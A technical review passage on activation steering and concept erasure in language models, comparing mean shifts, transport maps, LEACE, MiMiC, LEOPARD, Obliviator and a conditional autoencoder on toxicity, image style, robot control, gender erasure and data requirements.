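The mean shift did almost nothing on three of the four models, but it was at a clear disadvantage. It acted on one layer at an untuned strength of 1, while the researchers chose the best type of layer for ITI, Linear-AcT and LinEAS. Applying the mean shift at every layer cut Gemma's toxicity to 2.4%, but only by severely damaging the model, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 53% to 27%. DeepSeek's perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000.

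A likely cause is overshooting. If each vector comes from the unedited model, it measures the full gap between the groups at that layer, even though shifts at earlier layers have already closed part of it. The shifts then add up from layer to layer. Fitting the layers in order, as Mean-AcT does, prevents this without matching any variances.

ITI is a better baseline because the researchers tuned its strength, but they used one value for all four models. At that value, every model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia than it did without any edit. ITI could therefore have used a stronger shift before reaching the small rise in perplexity that LinEAS caused in three of the models. Even without a stronger shift, ITI beat Linear-AcT on Gemma.

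LinEAS did better than Linear-AcT on three models and slightly worse on DeepSeek. Both methods fit slopes, so this comparison mainly tests joint training, and partly the choice of layers, because the two methods worked best at different ones. Isolating the effect of the slope would require a version of LinEAS that trains only the shifts. Fitting took 564 seconds for LinEAS, 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI.

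Joint training helped most when the researchers applied two edits at once. They fitted separate maps for five concepts, such as night and elephants, and applied them in pairs while Gemma2-2B continued the words "Once upon a time". Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of the texts with Linear-AcT and 19% with a version of LinEAS that penalises editing many activations. For a single concept, Linear-AcT did better, with 82% against 73% for LinEAS without the penalty. Evidently, an accurate match for one concept doesn't guarantee that a second edit will still fit the activations after the first has changed them.

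### Edits that depend on the input

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* reports that CHaRS, which blends the shifts of nearby clusters, reduced toxicity more than earlier methods that fit layers in order, without harming perplexity or performance on other tasks. CHaRS does not match covariances within clusters, so its success supports using several mean shifts instead of one but is little evidence for or against matching variances.

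*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the strength of the edit instead of its direction. At each layer, a small classifier uses the activations to set the strength for each input. The researchers also trained these classifiers together with LinEAS maps. When the only training goal was to move the source group onto the target, the learned strengths were close to 1 for every input, and the method reduced to ordinary LinEAS. Nothing in that goal discouraged unnecessary edits, so they added a penalty for moving activations away from their original values.

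An adaptive strength would also work with a mean shift. If only the transport map had one in a comparison, the map's results would include the benefit of leaving harmless inputs alone, which comes from the adaptive strength.

### Is prompting enough?

People can also steer a model with instructions. In the toxicity tests by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way" slightly reduced toxicity on the harder prompts, but on the other set it raised toxicity in three of the four models, for example from 3.9% to 6.8% in Qwen-7B. Instructions worked much better for combining concepts. When asked to mention two concepts, Gemma2-2B included both in 17% of the texts, close to the 19% for LinEAS.

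*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on many concepts, finds that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many rarely active features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings with Gemma-2-9b-it and labels from several Stack Exchange forums. The two papers disagree about where a steering direction should come from, so their results don't settle whether to match more than the mean. But they suggest that the ranking of steering methods can change with the concepts and the setup.

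AxBench also illustrates a problem with the target group. One of its templates asks a language model for an ordinary answer to an instruction, and another asks for an answer that includes a given concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. If these answers form the source and target groups, the groups may differ in coherence as well as in the concept. A mean shift towards the target group would then pass on some of the incoherence, and matching the whole distribution would aim to reproduce all of it. Matching more than the mean is an advantage only if the user wants every property of the target examples.

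### Image style

Rodríguez and colleagues used the same maps on two image generators, SDXL and FLUX. The source group was 2,048 captions, and the target group was the same captions with style words added, such as "watercolor" or "cyberpunk". Because the groups otherwise match, the difference in their means reflects the style more than the subject of the picture.

At a strength of 1, Linear-AcT raised the share of SDXL images that a classifier recognised as having the chosen style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Mean-AcT also had its strongest effect at 1, so an untuned strength doesn't explain the cases where it did worse. In the researchers' examples, Mean-AcT failed to apply art nouveau to a picture of a plane on a lake, and failed to apply either art nouveau or impressionism to a picture of a fire engine. Linear-AcT applied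 all six styles to the plane picture successfully. The slope may matter for style, but a few example pictures are weak evidence.

The researchers also used maps to remove objects. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when a prompt says there isn't one. To prevent this, they fitted maps from captions that mention the elephant to the same captions without it. Linear-AcT removed unwanted objects more effectively than ITI and kept more of the rest of the image. ITI needed such a strong shift that the images lost their content altogether.

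In the LinEAS evaluation, ten people compared edited images for 100 combinations of prompt and style. Asked to pick the image that best blended the two while staying faithful to the original, they chose LinEAS over Linear-AcT and ITI 63% of the time. Yet LinEAS and Linear-AcT had nearly the same automatic style score, at 0.30 and 0.29. Either the score doesn't measure much of what people notice, or they preferred LinEAS more for its image quality than for its style.

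### Robot policies

The strongest claim that mean shifts are inadequate comes from robotics. Khayatan and colleagues studied two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, that generate a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In each model, a vision-language network processes the input, and a second network, the action expert, turns random noise into movements over several steps. They tried to change how fast a simulated robot arm moved, or how far it moved up and down, without making the robot fail its task.

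DiMaS, a transport method, made the arm faster or slower as intended in both models, and it controlled vertical movement in π0.5. The mean shift often had no reliable effect, and sometimes it moved a feature in the same direction whether the edit was meant to raise or lower it. Instructions such as "go faster" were no more reliable than the mean shift. DiMaS also slowed the arm on longer tasks, where the success rate fell from 96% to 90%. Its effect on speed mostly carried over to tasks not used to fit the map.

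However, Khayatan and colleagues applied the mean shift in the vision-language network and DiMaS in the action expert. Their measurements suggest that the action expert is the better place to steer. In SmolVLA, a linear classifier could tell fast movements from slow ones with nearly 100% accuracy in the expert's later steps, but with at most 87% accuracy in the vision-language network. The mean shift was therefore applied where fast and slow movements were harder to tell apart, and further from the output.

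They did test another kind of shift in both networks, which moves a vector along the weights of a linear regression until the predicted speed reaches a target value. This is a closer comparison, but regression weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means. A vector may also need only a tiny move to change the prediction. When the researchers plotted shifts just large enough to flip a classifier's decision, the shifted vectors nearly coincided with the originals.

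The same plots show that the fast and slow vectors form clouds of different shapes, so no shift can match them exactly. But an imperfect match can still steer well, as Mean-AcT did for toxicity. DiMaS doesn't fully match the distributions by default either, because it moves vectors only halfway to their destinations.

A shift at one layer can also change the shape of the output distribution, because the later layers are nonlinear. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) analyses this for robot policies that, like these two, turn noise into movements. The method steers them with added offsets. Let $p(a)$ be the probability density of a sequence of movements $a$ without steering, and $p_\alpha(a)$ the density with offsets of strength $\alpha$. For a fixed observation and instruction, and under some smoothness conditions,

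$$p_\alpha(a) = p(a)\,f_\alpha(a), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f_\alpha(a)] = 1 .$$

The factor $f_\alpha$ is above 1 for movements that the offsets make more likely and below 1 for movements they make less likely. It can raise the probability of one cluster of movements relative to another, which translating the movements themselves could not do. A mean shift might therefore still control speed, even though the fast and slow clouds have different shapes. A direct test would add the difference in means in the action expert, at the layer and steps where DiMaS acts, and tune its strength to match DiMaS's rate of task success.

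## What can still be read from the representation after each edit?

Suppose that a concept affects only how spread out the vectors are. On one coordinate, the first group follows $N(0, 1)$ and the second, which is equally large, follows $N(0, 9)$. Both means are zero, so a mean shift and LEACE leave the data unchanged, and by the guardedness theorem no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Yet values far from zero mostly come from the wide group. The two densities are equal where

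$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-x^2/18}, \qquad \text{so} \quad x^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3 \quad \text{and} \quad |x| \approx 1.57 .$$

A rule that assigns a point to the wide group if $|x|$ is above 1.57, and to the narrow group otherwise, correctly classifies 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide group, or 74% overall.

MiMiC would remove this difference by tripling every value in the narrow group.

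### Bias by neighbours

In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a similar problem in real data, as Singh and colleagues recount. Vectors can still cluster by gender after a linear method has hidden gender from linear classifiers, so a word's nearest neighbours can reveal its gender association. Gonen and Goldberg called this "bias by neighbours".

Singh and colleagues turned this into a quantity that they could analyse. Let $H_s$ and $H_s'$ be independent draws from the source group and $H_t$ a draw from the target group. The expected bias by neighbours compares distances within the source group to distances between the groups:

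$$B = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\lVert H_s - H_s'\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert H_s - H_t\rVert^2\,\Big| .$$

The average squared distance between two independent vectors is the squared distance between their means plus the total variance of each. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$B = \big|\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - \lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\big| .$$

A mean shift removes only the last term, so $B = 8$ remains in the example above. MiMiC equalises the means and covariances, so it makes $B$ zero whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

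This result concerns the average over all pairs of vectors, while clustering depends on the closest pairs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a vector's nearest neighbours may still reveal its concept. For example, the two three-coordinate groups from earlier, which differ only in the product of their coordinates, together form the eight corners of a cube. Two independent draws are an average squared distance of 6 apart whether they come from the same group or different groups, so $B = 0$. If each corner is replaced by a small, tight cloud of vectors, $B$ is still zero, but all of a vector's nearest neighbours come from its own cloud and therefore from its own group.

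Singh and colleagues also sampled 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours had the same gender label. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did. The researchers treat this as the chance rate because 52% of the biographies are men's. But random neighbours would match about 50% of the time ($0.52^2 + 0.48^2 \approx 0.50$), so slight clustering by gender may remain. The mean shift was less effective on this test.

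### Probing after a steering edit

A trained classifier may still succeed even when there is no clustering among 128 neighbours. Simai and colleagues tested several steering edits on the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using an equal number of toxic and non-toxic prompts. They trained new nonlinear probes to recover the original label from the edited vectors. They then applied the inverse of each edit and trained the probes again, as an adversary who knew the edit could.

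| Edit | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy after undoing the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | – |
| Mean shift | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Activation Addition | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MiMiC | 71.3 | 84.9 |

The mean shift made toxicity easier to read from the representation. Adding the same vector to every representation could not have done this, so the researchers presumably shifted only the toxic group. An edit that depends on the label can add information about the label, as Oracle LEACE does.

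The MiMiC result shows that a single probe can be misleading. If every vector goes through the same inverse map, undoing the edit cannot add information about toxicity. The edited vectors must then have already contained the information behind the 84.9%, and the first probes missed much of it.

### Why the first kernel erasers failed

One way to go beyond linear erasure is to run a linear eraser on nonlinear features of the vector, such as squares and products of its coordinates. A kernel makes this practical. It is a similarity score $k(x, y)$ equal to the inner product of the features of $x$ and $y$, so a method can use even infinitely many features without computing each one. Researchers built kernel versions of RLACE and SAL, but *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel did not generalise well to others.

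*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that these methods stop only linear classifiers that use the chosen features. A classifier can still predict the concept by using other features or by combining the same features nonlinearly.

The two groups of eight numbers from earlier (four copies each of −1 and 1, against one −2, six zeros and one 2) illustrate both problems. If the features are $x$ and $x^2$, their averages are 0 and 1 in both groups, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove. But the average of $x^4$ is 1 in the first group and 4 in the second, so a kernel that includes fourth powers reveals a difference. Even with only the original features, the rule "first group if $x^2$ is between 0.5 and 2" classifies all sixteen numbers correctly.

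### Measuring every kind of difference at once

Newer methods try to minimise a number that is zero only when the groups have identical distributions. One such number is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two groups' average kernel features. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y) .$$

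The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. If two distributions have the same average features under this kernel, they are the same distribution. For $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 9)$ with $\sigma = 1$, the three expectations are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.30, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx 0.20$ even though both means are 0.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between any two variables. For an edited vector $Z$ and a concept $C$, it is the sum of the squared covariances between their kernel features:

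$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C) = \lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\phi(Z), \psi(C)) \rVert^2 .$$

HSIC is the sum of squares of the covariances that LEACE sets to zero if the features are the coordinates of $Z$ and the group indicators. With a Gaussian kernel on $Z$, HSIC is zero only if $Z$ and $C$ are independent, in which case no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict $C$ from $Z$ better than a constant guess.

To estimate HSIC from $n$ examples, researchers compute a matrix $K$ of similarities between the vectors and a matrix $L$ of similarities between the labels. The estimate is $\mathrm{tr}(KJLJ)/n^2$, where multiplying by the matrix $J$ subtracts averages.

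For a two-valued concept, HSIC is proportional to squared MMD. If the groups have shares $p$ and $1 - p$ and the label features are group indicators, then $\mathrm{HSIC} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The methods below therefore penalise essentially the same quantity to remove gender, but they differ in which edits they allow and how they preserve everything else.

### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger remove the concept by deleting part of the space. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection $P = UU^\top$ that keeps $r$ dimensions. Writing $P_1$ and $P_0$ for the two groups' distributions after the projection, LEOPARD minimises

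$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_1, P_0) .$$

The first term keeps $UU^\top$ close to an exact projection, and a final step replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest exact projection. The researchers average over kernel widths by combining five Gaussian kernels. For a concept with more than two values, they sum the MMD terms over all pairs of groups.

The method assumes that all information about the concept lies in a linear subspace that the projection can delete. In the example with $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 9)$, it would have to delete the whole coordinate, although rescaling one group would make the distributions equal. Its advantages are that the projection is irreversible and preserves distances within the subspace it keeps.

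MMD does not specifically target the means, and Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD alone was poor at removing strong linear signals. They therefore introduced a cascaded version that applies an orthogonal version of LEACE before LEOPARD. For the same number of remaining dimensions, the cascaded version consistently hid the concept better than LEOPARD alone. No theorem gives the right value of $r$. They suggest setting a limit on how well a probe may do and choosing the largest $r$ that meets it.

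### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, uses neural networks instead of a projection and works in several rounds. In round $i$, a small network turns the current vectors $X_i$ into new vectors $Z$. Its training objective is to minimise

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C) - \tau_0\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, X) - \tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, X_i) - \tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, Y),$$

where $X$ is the original representation, $Y$ is a task label such as profession, and the $\tau$s are weights. The first term removes the concept, and the others keep $Z$ dependent on information that is worth preserving. The unsupervised version omits the last term, so it doesn't need task labels.

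A second step finds functions of $Z$ that vary strongly with the variables to preserve but have no covariance with the concept's features. The values of these functions are the input for the next round. When one network did everything in a single round, gender accuracy fell at first but levelled off above chance.

An HSIC of zero over the whole population would guarantee erasure. But the networks are trained to minimise an estimate of it from a finite sample, and the problem is not convex, so training may never reach zero. Akbari and colleagues say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is an open problem.

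### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues also penalise HSIC between the edited vector and the concept, but they preserve the remaining information differently. An encoder $e$ compresses the representation $X$ into a code $Z = e(X)$ of 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ then tries to reconstruct $X$ from the code and the concept label. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - d(Z, C)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C) .$$

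The decoder gets the gender label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain gender. Everything else the decoder needs must come from the code.

Simai and colleagues argue that reconstruction preserves information better than Obliviator's HSIC terms. Multiplying $Z$ by a tiny number loses no information, since anyone can reverse it, but it pushes $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z)$ towards zero when the kernel width is fixed. Obliviator rescales its vectors to prevent this, but they show that a higher HSIC still does not generally mean more information.

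Their guarantee assumes that $X = f(U, C)$, where $U$ stands for everything about the input other than the concept. It also assumes that $U$ is independent of $C$ and that no two combinations of $U$ and $C$ give the same representation. Let $I(X; Z)$ be the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$, which measures how much the code reveals about the representation, and let $H(X \mid C)$ be the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $C$ is known. If the code is independent of the concept, then

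$$I(X; Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C) .$$

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, and then no code that is independent of the concept can contain more information about $X$. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness. The theorem assumes that the code is independent of the concept and proves that it loses nothing else. As the researchers make clear, the theorem does not prove that training will find such a code.

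The assumption that $U$ is independent of the concept fails for the biographies, because a person's profession is part of $U$ and correlates with gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this kind of dependence with a $U$ that had three coordinates and a concept that depended on the first one to an adjustable degree. Breaking the assumption did not weaken the erasure in this simple case, as a nonlinear probe stayed at chance at every setting. It did reduce the useful information in the code, which kept the two unrelated coordinates almost perfectly but lost more of the first as the dependence grew.

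The same conflict appears in real data on toxicity. When Simai and colleagues sorted the Qwen2.5-7B prompts into 20 topics, topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that kept the topics fully readable could not push the best probe below that level. When they used the decoder to switch toxic representations to non-toxic ones, probes recovered the original label 77.1% of the time. That is higher than the first result for MiMiC but lower than the result after undoing MiMiC, and the autoencoder's edit has no inverse.

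### How much gender is left?

The table compares these methods on BERT representations of the biographies, using nonlinear probes for gender. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct about 54% of the time. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods that erase a concept by spreading out the vectors within each group. Both LEOPARD results are for the cascaded version.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
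|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, supervised | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |
| Conditional autoencoder, λ = 5 | 54.7 | 72.3 |

The results down to LEOPARD come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest from Simai and colleagues. With gender accuracy at about 56%, profession accuracy was 13 percentage points higher with the conditional autoencoder than with supervised Obliviator, even though the autoencoder used no profession labels. It also did better on representations from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama.

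The two studies are not strictly comparable. Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs and used standard scikit-learn probes. Simai and colleagues trained larger probes three times and reported the highest gender accuracy, which is a stricter test. However, they trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported only the seed with the best trade-off. They did the same for Obliviator, so their comparison with it is fair, but a user who trains either method once should expect somewhat worse results.

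Accuracy is also only one way to measure what is left. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated a description length, which reflects how hard it is for a probe to learn the concept. By this measure, FaRM hid gender better than LEOPARD (237 kilobits against about 193), although gender could be predicted more accurately after FaRM.

### Why a failed probe does not prove independence

For two equally large groups, the accuracy of the best possible classifier is

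$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region. For $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 9)$, it is about 0.48, which gives the 74% from the start of this section. A probe's true accuracy puts a lower limit on this distance but no upper limit. Independence requires a distance of exactly zero, and no number of failed probes can establish that.

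After Akbari and colleagues erased gender with a single large network, neural network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, which classifies vectors by their kernel similarity to stored examples, reached about 80%. When the researchers compressed the same vectors to fewer dimensions, the neural network probes did about as well as the support vector machine, so the original vectors still contained information about gender that the probes had been unable to learn.

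Akbari and colleagues also tested whether a flexible probe could fit its own training data. After Obliviator's final round, a network with five hidden layers did little better than chance on the data it was trained on. This is stronger evidence that the groups overlap than a low test score alone, but it still depends on the choice of probe.

Simai and colleagues tried other kinds of probe on their codes. On the biographies, a support vector machine recovered gender with 54.3% accuracy, a four-layer network with 55.6%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 56.8%. They also erased a dialect label, used as a proxy for race, from a set of tweets where chance was 50.1%. The network reached 52.9%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Some clustering by group therefore survived, and testing with the network alone would have missed most of it.

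They also tested independence directly on two sets of tweets. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether HSIC is unusually high with the real labels compared with the shuffled ones. At the 5% level they chose, about one test in 20 should reject independence by chance even when it holds. The table shows how many of 20 separate samples led to a rejection.

| Data | 1,000 tweets per sample | 2,000 | 5,000 |
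|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT representations, both sets | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Codes, set for detecting mentions of other users | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Codes, set for classifying sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The codes still depend on dialect, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on both sets. The researchers did not report this test for gender, but the 56.8% from nearest neighbours suggests that some dependence remains there too.

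### Is general nonlinear erasure intractable?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that no tractable method can protect a concept from every nonlinear adversary without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which would be infeasible to decode without the key under standard assumptions in computer science. If the data-generating process is known in detail, it may be possible to break the links between the concept and the representation at their source.

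A larger version of the cube example shows why kernel methods offer no general protection. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, each randomly −1 or 1, and the product of 30 secret coordinates determines the group. Any set of coordinates that leaves out at least one of the 30 has the same joint distribution in both groups. With a Gaussian kernel of any width, the squared MMD is below $10^{-50}$, so LEOPARD, Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder would all have practically nothing to minimise. Yet anyone who knows the 30 coordinates can read the group perfectly. Someone who only suspects this kind of code could find them from about 800 labelled vectors by treating the signs as zeros and ones and solving linear equations modulo 2, although this attack would also fail if the group were hidden with proper encryption instead.

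The results on real data do not refute the conjecture. The researchers tested a few kinds of probe rather than every possible adversary, and the permutation tests detected remaining dependence. The erasers also damaged the representations. At $\lambda = 5$, the conditional autoencoder reduced profession accuracy from about 80% to 72%, although some loss is unavoidable when profession and gender are correlated.

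But the conjecture concerns the worst case, and gender in BERT is far from it. An ordinary probe reads gender from the original vectors with 99.4% accuracy, so the information is not in anything like an encrypted form. For concepts like this, the experiments show that an eraser can reduce the accuracy of several kinds of probe to within about three points of chance while keeping most of the task accuracy.

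The worst case could become more relevant if a model continues to be trained while an eraser is applied to its representations. Belrose and colleagues raise the possibility that the model would learn to encode the concept in completely nonlinear ways, which a linear eraser would not remove.

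## What else does each edit change, and how much data does it need?

The formulas for mean shifts, LEACE and transport maps use the true means, covariances or distributions of the groups, but in practice people estimate these from a sample of labelled inputs and then apply the edit to other inputs. An edit that matches more of the distribution requires estimating more from the same sample.

### How many numbers the data must determine

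A representation in Llama2-7b has 4,096 coordinates, so a group's mean has 4,096 numbers and its covariance matrix has 8,390,656 distinct numbers. The table shows how many numbers each edit estimates for two groups.

| Edit | What it estimates | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Two means | 1,536 | 8,192 |
| Linear-AcT | A slope and an intercept per coordinate | 1,536 | 8,192 |
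| LEACE | Two means and the pooled covariance | 296,832 | 8,398,848 |
| MiMiC | Two means and two covariances | 592,128 | 16,789,504 |

Means are the easiest to estimate. With 700 sentences per group, the average of a single coordinate is typically off by about 4% of its standard deviation, but these errors add up over thousands of coordinates. If all 4,096 coordinates have variance 1, the error in the estimated $\delta$ has an average squared length of $2 \times 4{,}096/700 \approx 11.7$, or a length of about 3.4. If the true $\delta$ has a length of only 2, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with it. The mean shift then moves each activation by the true $\delta$ plus a longer error in a random direction.

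Covariances are much harder to estimate. A covariance estimated from $n$ vectors can show variance in at most $n - 1$ directions. With 700 vectors, at least 3,397 of the 4,096 directions appear to have no variance. MiMiC's formula divides by the source group's standard deviations, so it is undefined when any of these is zero. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, multiplies by zero in those directions instead, which deletes whatever a new vector contains there.

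With more vectors than coordinates, the estimated covariance is invertible but still noisy. If the data are Gaussian and the true standard deviation is 1 in every direction, the estimated standard deviations in high dimensions range from about $1 - \sqrt{d/n}$ to $1 + \sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of vectors. With four vectors per coordinate, they range from 0.5 to 1.5. Even with a perfect estimate for the target group, MiMiC would then needlessly double part of each vector. Getting every direction within 10% takes 100 vectors per coordinate, or 409,600 vectors for Llama2-7b. For the biographies, which have 768 coordinates, 100,000 examples of one gender give errors of up to about 9%, but a few hundred sentences are too few to reach 10%.

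LEACE also uses a covariance, but it needs a good estimate less than MiMiC does. For two groups, the matrix

$$P_M = I - \frac{\delta\,\delta^\top M}{\delta^\top M\,\delta}$$

sends $\delta$ to zero for every positive definite matrix $M$. LEACE sets $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ because this makes the edit smallest. A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ therefore makes the edit larger than necessary, but the groups' means still become equal. An error in $\delta$ is more serious, because part of the true difference in means then survives.

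### Shrinkage, PCA and simpler maps

Shrinkage makes a noisy covariance usable by blending it with a simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I .$$

Here $\tau$ is the average variance of the coordinates, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The blend raises the smallest estimated variances, lowers the largest, and weakens real correlations. Any $\alpha$ above zero makes the matrix invertible. At $\alpha = 1$, MiMiC becomes a mean shift combined with a single scale factor for all directions, and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore partly determines how much of the covariance the edit matches.

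Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of coordinates instead, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. Singh and colleagues used it to compress Llama2's vectors from 4,096 to 768 numbers, which cuts the size of each covariance matrix by a factor of 28. This works well when a separate classifier uses the compressed vectors. Steering a model requires restoring the other 3,328 directions before the next layer, and any trace of the concept in them stays unedited. A low-variance direction can still separate the groups well. For example, if the standard deviation within each group is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.4, the groups barely overlap in that direction, even though its total variance is only 0.05.

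A third option is to restrict the map. CHaRS assumes equal covariances within paired clusters, and Linear-AcT ignores correlations. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that Linear-AcT's slopes and intercepts take up 0.91 MB for 52 layers of Gemma2-2B with 2,304 activations each. Full matrices for the same layers would take up about 1.1 GB in total.

### Why Wasserstein distances need so much data

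Matching whole distributions without assuming a shape is even harder. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube. Balls of radius $r$ around $n$ samples cover at most a constant times $n r^d$ of the volume, so the distance from a new point to its nearest sample is typically of order $n^{-1/d}$. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/d}$, because the mass between the samples must be moved about that far to reach them.

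Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin proved in 2015 that the average error of $W_2$ with $n$ samples falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 4 and the tails are not too heavy. Richard Dudley had found the same rate for a related distance in 1969. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions and about $10^{231}$ times as much in 768. Real representations may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, and the rate would then depend on that lower dimension.

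Two samples can look far apart even when they come from the same distribution. Suppose we draw two samples of 1,000 vectors from a standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates. The true distance between the groups is zero, but the best matching of the samples has an average squared distance of more than 7,700, only slightly less than the 8,192 for random pairs. This distance comes from having too few samples, so a map that sends each vector to its match mostly fits noise.

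Stronger assumptions or weaker goals avoid the problem. The maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, which LEOPARD minimises, can be estimated from $n$ samples with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. Optimal transport with entropic regularisation has the same rate, but the constant can grow very quickly as the regularisation weakens. Stronger regularisation needs less data but pulls the edited vectors towards the target mean.

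Computation also limits how many samples can be used. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) note that a transport plan computed from samples converges to the true plan as the samples grow, if the true plan is unique. But for samples of size $n$ and $m$, an exact solver typically needs on the order of $(n+m)\,nm\log(n+m)$ operations and produces a table with $nm$ entries. For two groups of 100,000 vectors each, storing every entry would take about 40 GB. Entropic regularisation reduces the operations to the order of $nm$ but makes nearly every entry nonzero, whereas most entries of an exact plan are zero. De Lara and colleagues therefore used exact plans and stored only the nonzero entries.

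### Inputs unlike the sample

A mean shift moves every vector by the same amount, so an error in $\delta$ affects all inputs equally. The main risk of a mean shift is pushing the tail of a wide source group past a narrower target. A fitted slope can correct this, but the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the mean. If the right map is $3 + 2x$ and the estimated slope is 2.2, the edit is off by 0.2 at $x = 1$ and by 1.2 at $x = 6$. LEACE's moves also grow with distance, but only along $\delta$. In CHaRS, each shift is a weighted average of differences between cluster centres, so it can't be longer than the largest of those differences unless it is scaled up.

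Linear-AcT edits only activations within the range of the source sample. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this rule by trying nine ranges for reducing toxicity in Gemma2-2B, from the middle fifth of the observed values to no limit. Among the ranges that raised perplexity by less than one point, the full observed range reduced toxicity most. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

The rule leaves some ordinary activations unedited. If a new value comes from the same continuous distribution as $n$ earlier ones, its chance of falling outside their range is $2/(n+1)$. With 500 sentences this chance is 0.4%, but a layer of Gemma2-2B has 2,304 activations, so about nine would fall outside for a typical source input. The rule also creates a jump at the edge of the range. If the sample's highest value is 2 and the edit adds 3, an activation of 1.9 becomes 4.9 while one of 2.1 stays the same.

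The gate in COBRAS checks whole vectors, so it can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values that checking each coordinate separately would miss. Dalili and colleagues added it because several strong steering methods improved truthfulness scores but substantially worsened answers to exam questions and school mathematics problems. The representation of a mathematics prompt may happen to point in the undesired direction and receive a strong edit, even though the prompt is nothing like the examples used to fit the method.

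To measure how well the samples cover a prompt's vector $x$, they compute

$$\Big(\sum_j \varphi_j\,K(x, h_j^-)\Big)\Big(\sum_i \psi_i\,K(x, h_i^+)\Big),$$

where $h_j^-$ and $h_i^+$ are the undesired and desired samples, $K$ gives more weight to nearby samples, and the weights $\varphi_j$ and $\psi_i$ come from the fitted bridge. They compare this score with the scores of held-out prompts of the intended kind. The gate acts when the score is unusually low. Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate that works with other steering methods, so a mean shift can have the same protection.

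### Which vectors to edit

LEACE can edit every vector, and because it is a projection, applying it a second time changes nothing. In one-way steering, vectors already in the target group should not move, so the result depends on how accurately we guess each vector's group.

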